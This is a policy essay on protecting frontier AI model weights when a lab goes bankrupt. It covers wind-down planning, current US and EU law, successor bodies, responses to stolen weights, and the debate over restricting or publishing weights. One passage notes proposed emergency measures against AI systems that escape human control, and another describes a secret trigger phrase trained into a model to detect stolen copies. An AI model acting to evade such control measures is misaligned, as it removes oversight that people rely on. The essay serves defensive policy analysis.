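Suppose a lab has 600 employees, 40 of whom work on security. It sells access to one model and hasn't released another that is better at hacking. It has 19 copies altogether: 12 on rented servers, four in its own data centre, two backups, and one that a partner company runs under licence. On day 1 a lender refuses to extend a loan, and on day 30 the lab closes.

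| Day | Event | What the plan provides | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lender refuses, and the board starts the plan | Notice to authorities | Officials learn about the crisis from the news a week later and don't know whom to call |
| 3 | Staff check where the weights are | An inventory | They find 17 copies and miss the two backups, one of which is the unreleased model |
| 8 | The news gets out, and competitors start hiring | Pay for key staff to stay | 25 of the 40 security staff leave, and nobody watches the systems at night |
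| 12 | The lab files for bankruptcy with little cash | A security fund | The lab can't pay its monitoring company while it waits for the court to approve a loan |
| 15 | The lab dismisses 400 employees | Revocation of access | Some of their accounts still work, as do those of several contractors |
| 22 | Bidders and government agencies ask for the models | A named successor | Several of them get copies "for safekeeping" |
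| 27 | Staff prepare to close the data centre | Rules for sealing and deletion | The trustee keeps everything in case it is valuable, or an angry engineer deletes it all |

If the plan works, on day 30 the successor has one sealed copy of each model, the partner still has its licensed copy, and staff have deleted the other 16 copies. The successor then has to guard two files offline instead of a busy service with 600 employees.

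Some parts of the plan can partly replace others. Experienced staff might remember the backups even if nobody had listed them, and a good inventory would let outsiders finish the work if the staff had left. Losing both the staff and the inventory is much worse, because nobody would know the two backups existed. The successor might then assure the government that it had every copy when it didn't.

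The security team wouldn't cost much compared with the rest of the lab. If each of the 40 staff normally costs $30,000 a month, employing them at 1.5 times that rate for three months would cost $5.4 million. That is about 1% of annual revenue for a lab that earns $500 million a year. Three months would cover the 30 days and another two months for a bankruptcy sale. A slower sale would need a larger fund, and the successor would need its own money after the sale.

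### What current law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A lab that put a wind-down plan in its framework would therefore be legally required to carry it out, but a fine wouldn't deter a company that already can't pay its debts.

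The law's reporting rule leaves out most thefts, because unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A lab that discovered a theft before anyone had used the copy might not have to report it under this rule, even though a warning would be most useful then. The developer has 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

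SB 53 defines a developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so a buyer that acquired the weights at auction and ran them unchanged might fall outside the law. The law's most useful provision in a collapse may be its whistleblower protection. If managers stopped paying for security, the law would prohibit retaliation against an employee responsible for handling serious safety incidents who told the attorney general about a catastrophic risk.

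New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's law, but covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's Department of Financial Services. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* adds that large developers must file a statement with their contact details and, if privately held, information about their owners. These records could help officials find the people responsible for a failing lab. The department also supervises banks and closed Signature Bank in March 2023, so staff in its new AI office will have colleagues who have handled a sudden collapse.

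The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). It calls for adequate protection against theft throughout a model's lifecycle, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This should include retired models for as long as the lab keeps them. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, apparently even if no one has been hurt.

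Parts of the European code could support a wind-down plan. The code calls on a company's management to provide enough staff, money and computing power to manage serious risks. It also calls on developers to identify foreseeable conditions under which they could no longer justify a model's risks, and to update their report to the EU's AI Office if one of these conditions occurs. A lab could list the loss of its security team as such a condition, but the code doesn't specifically call for that.

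None of the three appears to cover insolvency. They don't require a lab to name a successor, keep a security fund or decide what will happen to its weights if it closes.

Two recent proposals for federal law would only partly help. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that labs report unauthorised access to sensitive weights even when nobody has been hurt, whereas California requires a report only if someone has. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's plan from August 2026, would let senior officials immediately halt dangerous activities at a lab or recall a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Officials might use this power to stop a reckless transfer of weights, but someone would still have to fund the staff who guard them.

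### Who could take over?

In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that failed labs become public agencies. The labs' research teams would work like the national laboratories, and their data centres would become regulated utilities. The essay is about who should develop AI and says little about protecting model weights while a lab is collapsing.

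This would probably be too slow as an emergency measure, because Congress would have to create and fund the agencies. It could also drive away the people who know the systems. Schneier and Sanders want pay in line with the civil service, and accept that employees who object may leave. That may be reasonable for a permanent agency, but in the first weeks the security staff need higher pay so that they stay.

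They expect democratic oversight to make the models serve the public. Some readers of Schneier's blog objected that the current administration would use the labs for authoritarian control. A company can refuse to let its models be used for mass surveillance, as Anthropic did, but a public agency would find it much harder to refuse its own government. The essay also says that the most important models could become "open", but doesn't explain whether this includes publishing the weights. If it does, the takeover itself would put the models beyond anyone's control.

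Under New Consensus's more detailed plan, a new federal agency modelled on the FDIC would take control of any AI company that hospitals, banks or government agencies couldn't easily replace. It would freeze the weights, keep the service running and turn the company into a non-profit research institute or public utility. Premiums from AI companies and a tax on advanced chips and large training runs would pay for it. Staff would keep their jobs at closer to private-sector salaries, so expertise would be easier to retain than under civil-service pay.

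If the law and agency were already in place, a takeover could be fast. New Consensus points out that the FDIC has dealt with more than 500 failed banks since 2008, typically over a weekend. But the speed came partly from having a successor ready, since in most of those cases the FDIC sold the bank to another one it had lined up beforehand. Few organisations could take over a frontier lab that quickly.

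The power to take over a lab could also be misused. The agency could act when it judged a company to be "failing or likely to fail". Start-ups that lose billions of dollars a year might meet that description at almost any time, so a government could use the power against a lab that had refused an order. Requiring a judge to confirm that the company is insolvent would make this harder.

New Consensus's formula for valuing a company's assets is also flawed. It counts only intellectual property that has already earned money, so an unreleased model would be valued at nothing. Managers who expected a takeover would have a reason to sell or license such a model quickly, even if it were the most dangerous one they had.

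A guaranteed rescue might encourage labs to take more risks. New Consensus tries to prevent this by wiping out the shareholders and taking back executives' bonuses from the previous five years. However, the government would take over the company's senior debt, so the company's main lenders would have less reason to worry about how well it was run. A wind-down plan is less likely to encourage risk-taking because it guarantees only that someone will guard the weights, so the company can still fail and its lenders can still lose money.

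A court-appointed administrator is probably the best choice for the first few weeks after an AI lab fails. Britain uses special administrators for companies that provide essential services. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, the High Court appointed administrators whose duty was to keep customers supplied, and the government lent money to fund this. Octopus Energy took over the business just over a year later. An administrator for an AI lab could likewise have a duty to protect the weights that takes priority over raising money for creditors.

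A judge could appoint an administrator within days, and could hear objections if officials tried to use the models improperly. But most insolvency specialists know nothing about protecting a frontier model, so the administrator would depend on the lab's own engineers. It would make sense for courts to approve a few people in advance and pair them with security experts. An administrator who relied on government loans might still find it hard to refuse the government's requests, although a security fund would reduce that pressure.

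A permanent successor that took over several labs would be a more attractive target, since one break-in could give a thief all their models. To reduce that risk, it could keep sealed copies at separate sites with different keys. Sealing the models would work less well for a research institute like the one New Consensus proposes, because outside academics would need regular access to them.

### After a model escapes

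*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer can restrict or shut down its own service after an incident. These measures wouldn't work on a stolen copy of the model. Other measures might, depending on whether one thief has the weights or anyone can download them.

| Step | If one group has a copy | If copies are public |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and seizing the weights | Worth trying in the first hours or days | No longer useful |
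| Warning likely targets | Can focus on the group's probable victims | Still works, but has to reach almost everyone |
| Denying large-scale computing | Can delay a large operation | Can limit some large operations, but not thousands of small ones |
| Speeding up patches | Works | Works, and is more urgent |

The response can't start until someone notices the theft. Alarms on outgoing traffic may detect it in progress. A lab can also train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on suspicious AI services. A matching answer would be strong evidence that the service was running the lab's model, but a thief might have retrained the model to remove this behaviour. If the lab has closed, its successor needs to know the phrase and have someone to run the checks.

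A useful warning would describe what the model can do, name the organisations most at risk and recommend what they should change. Software flaws the model has already found should go privately to the companies that can fix them, because publishing them would help other attackers. The European code calls for developers' incident reports to include recommendations for the authorities. A lab could use its safety tests to draft most of the warning before each model's release, so that a successor could send it even if the people who ran the tests had left.

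Denying the thief computing power is harder. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider the technology for tracking chip shipments and monitoring data centres ready to use. Chips that report their own location and models that run only on particular hardware don't yet have working prototypes.

Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent many chips. This might catch someone running 10,000 agents, which would take roughly 245 chips for the example model. But the same person could rent 31 servers of eight chips each under different names, so the companies would have to compare their records. Someone who wanted only private answers would need just one server. Searching customers' storage for the stolen file wouldn't help much, because encrypting it or changing a single weight would prevent an exact match.

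In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers more drastic measures against AI systems that escape human control, such as shutting down data centres, networks or even power supplies. He argues that authorities must eliminate the threat before they restore services, or it will return. Eliminating every copy of stolen weights would be almost impossible, since a copy on a portable drive survives without power. A shutdown would therefore only delay the thief, while doing enormous damage to everyone else.

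A delay still helps if defenders use the time. In the earlier example, the thief was ready in month 2. With a one-month delay, a region that finishes its defences in month 3 would never be exposed, but a region that finishes in month 9 would still be exposed for six months instead of seven. For slow regions, faster patching matters more than the delay.

OpenAI recommends giving trusted defenders advanced AI to help them find threats earlier and respond faster. After a theft, their best tool might be the stolen model itself, because it could search important software for the same flaws the thief is likely to find. This would work only if the lab or its successor still had a copy and enough chips to run it. That is another reason to seal a dangerous model instead of deleting every copy, at least until public models are equally capable.

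A flaw can be found and still go unpatched, as WannaCry showed. Governments could pay for emergency technicians and replacement equipment, so that a hospital could update its systems without cancelling appointments. They can also sometimes act directly. In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to delete backdoors that hackers had left on hundreds of private email servers in the United States, though the owners still had to install the missing updates themselves.

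## Is concentrated control safer than wide distribution?

People disagree about how many organisations should hold dangerous models. One side wants a few well-guarded holders. The other expects capabilities to spread whatever anyone does, and wants societies to prepare before they do. Wind-down plans and emergency patches are useful however many organisations hold such models.

### The case for keeping dangerous capabilities scarce

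Hendrycks and colleagues would let a powerful technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put AI that can design pathogens or attack critical infrastructure in the second group, because a virus multiplies while researchers are still developing a vaccine, and a power company may spend years running software that it can't easily update. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is much easier to defend.

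One proposal would control chips, model weights and public AI services. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that names the buyer, and the chips could disable themselves outside approved countries. Governments would agree to ban publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Labs would verify their customers' identities, so that a scientist could get help that an anonymous user couldn't.

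The case for export controls on chips is that governments can count chips, unlike ideas or files. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This is a good reason to think chip controls can slow the training of new models, but a weaker reason to think they can prevent the use of stolen ones, because a thief could run the example model on eight chips.

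The paper asks labs for enough security to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who would leak a model on principle, roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. It doesn't ask them to keep out the most capable states, because that could take years and drive away Chinese researchers, who make up a double-digit percentage of the research staff at most American AI companies. It argues that publication of a model could be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because publication would give the model to terrorists, who are much more likely than a superpower to build a biological weapon with it. That is plausible as long as the rival guards its stolen copy well.

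### The case for preparing instead

Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, objects in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that this strategy gets harder to enforce every year. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. She says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

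She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. Governments could use this time to help infrastructure companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. They could lengthen it by delaying the release of new capabilities or by forecasting them earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made the related argument that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

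Toner doesn't promise that this will work. If AI advances very quickly, the buffer may be too short, and a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Theft can also end the buffer early for one attacker without anyone else knowing.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also prefer preparation, partly because they doubt that a model can recognise misuse. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. They would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters, browsers and the companies that sell DNA. They also expect AI to help defenders, who can use it to find flaws in their own systems before an attacker does.

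*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared. The essay also predicts that enforcement will become more intrusive, with licences for new models and perhaps limits on where researchers can work. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later lifted these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

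Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weakest on who would build the resilience they call for. They admit that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended, and that the American government is bad at the coordination resilience requires. Britain's experience with WannaCry supports this concern, since many NHS trusts hadn't installed a free patch two months after its release. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument about slow updates is strongest for these organisations.

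The two sides partly agree. Toner supports short delays before a new capability becomes public, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They differ from Hendrycks and colleagues mainly over whether restrictions can last. Restricting a model for six months requires keeping its weights secure for that long, while a permanent ban requires every holder to keep them secure indefinitely, even through bankruptcies and changes of government.

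### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research group describes as a rough note, considers whether Western countries should merge their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Such a merger would be the most concentrated option short of a world monopoly.

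A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them, and probably the government's best protection. But some weaknesses depend on total size, so a huge project might have as many employees and buildings to protect as several smaller ones. It would also be a more valuable target, so rivals might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought is unsure whether a merger would make theft more or less likely overall. It thinks a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger reason to try.

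An example with invented numbers shows why fewer thefts might not mean less danger. Suppose five labs each have an independent 10% chance of losing their weights in a year. The chance that at least one does is 41%, against 10% for a single project with equally good security. Suppose also that a model stolen from one of the five labs puts the thief two months ahead of what everyone else can use, because the labs compete to release similar models. The single project sells little to outsiders, so a model stolen from it puts the thief 12 months ahead. Multiplying each probability by the months gained gives an expected lead of about 0.8 months with five labs and 1.2 months with the single project. The single project would have to reduce its risk of theft below about 7% to make the thief's expected lead smaller than with five labs. A real single project might be much more secure, or might share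 its models more widely.

Concentration also makes it harder to replace a project that fails. In November 2023, Microsoft could have hired most of OpenAI's staff and kept running its models. If there were only one project and it collapsed, no other company would have the experience to take over. But its government would be very unlikely to let it go bankrupt, so a coup or a disputed election would be a more likely cause of failure.

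Forethought mainly worries that the people in charge would have too much power. With no competitor, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and a small group might use the project's models to seize permanent control of the country, even if the weights were never stolen or leaked.

Some remedies for concentrated power make model weights harder to secure. Forethought suggests that a leading project could be required to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best model. This would limit its lead, but each sale would create another copy to guard. Requiring the project to sell cheap access through an API would be safer, though buyers would still depend on it.

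Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It expects the government could protect several projects well enough. Hendrycks and colleagues make a leading case for nonproliferation, but they also favour several holders and oppose a single American project to build superintelligence, because satellites could easily find it and China might attack it.

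### The 2026 debate on open-weight models

The American order of June 2026 made the dispute more urgent for other countries. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that French President Macron warned at that month's G7 summit of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". Nobody can switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded. By mid-2026, Chinese models processed about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models.

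On 24 July an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defended publishing model weights. Microsoft and Nvidia both posted copies, and Nvidia sells the chips that many users of open-weight models need. The letter compares these models to open-source software, which anyone can study and improve, and which now supports most of the internet and parts of the American military. The comparison is good evidence that openness can produce widely useful technology. It is less helpful on misuse, because nobody can remove a dangerous ability from copies of a model that other people hold, whereas programmers can fix a flaw in open-source software.

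Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight models aren't inherently less secure than closed ones, and that American rules penalising them would leave other countries to lead in open models. The first claim depends on whose security is at issue. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep its data private, but the developer can't stop a criminal from running the same model.

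R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access to one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. If the capability is already public elsewhere, the restriction probably only determines who can use it easily. But making the capability harder to use for a few months can still be worthwhile if defenders use that time.

Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, says its main concern is that authoritarian states will use powerful AI for military superiority or repression, whether or not the weights are open. It suggests the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. Neither an American ban on publishing weights nor better security at American labs would stop that. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position on publication, in which a risk assessment determines how openly a developer may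 release each model. This seems sensible, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a developer in another country can ignore the decision.

China's policy may matter more than any American rule. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July to encourage open source, a day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. But nine days before the speech, Reuters had reported that China's commerce ministry was discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai possible limits on foreign access to the country's best models. According to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, the options went as far as barring public release. A later CNAS article, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, says that Beijing has announced draft export controls, which may signal a shift away from its long support for open-weight models.

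If China stopped publishing its best models, the open-weight lag could grow. In the earlier worked example, the open-weight model appeared in month 4, so the region that needed nine months to defend itself was exposed for five months even without a theft. If the model appeared in month 10 instead, the region would be ready in time. But a thief who had the closed model working by month 2 would still expose the region for seven months. Keeping models closed therefore protects slow regions only while the labs keep their weights secure, and it makes each theft more valuable.

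### What export controls can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, because people need them to run even a model whose weights are public.

The US Commerce Department extended its chip controls in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre they know will give certain foreign companies access to large amounts of computing power. The rule covers companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other restricted countries, including Russia and Iran. It closes a gap that let these companies rent abroad the chips they couldn't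 import. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had said these controls didn't apply to providing computing power, so a company might challenge the department's authority in court.

The threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Training a frontier model takes far more than that, so the rule could slow Chinese developers, but it would do little to stop misuse of a model that already exists. By the earlier estimate, 245 chips could run 10,000 agents using the example model, so a company just below the threshold could run about 30,000. The rule wouldn't cover a criminal group based in an unrestricted country. This fits Toner's view that chip controls are more useful for limiting who can train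 the best models than for keeping a fixed level of capability away from terrorists.

The November rule also formally cancelled a January 2025 regulation that dealt with weights directly. The regulation required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one, so the controls would have loosened as open-weight models improved. The government never enforced it. Officials can still send a lab an individual order, as they did in June, but without the regulation, a lab planning to sell or move its weights has less idea in advance of what they will allow.

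### Disagreements about facts and about power

Better evidence could settle some of this dispute. If open-weight models reliably took two years to match closed ones, restrictions would give defenders far more time than they do with a lag of several months. It would also help to know how quickly hospitals and power companies can fix flaws when they have money and good tools, and whether current models help trained people in a real laboratory. The answers may favour openness for hacking capabilities and restriction for biological ones. Whether the United States could protect five labs as well as one is also partly a factual question, but it may be impossible to answer before someone tries.

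Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also see an inescapable tension between defending against superintelligence, which calls for central control, and defending against people who misuse AI, which calls for spreading power and resources more widely. People who fear terrorists more than governments will accept controls that people who fear governments more will reject.

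The same is true between countries. An American official may think it safest for a few American companies to hold the best models under US government supervision. A French official could agree that this makes theft less likely and still prefer a weaker model that France can run itself.
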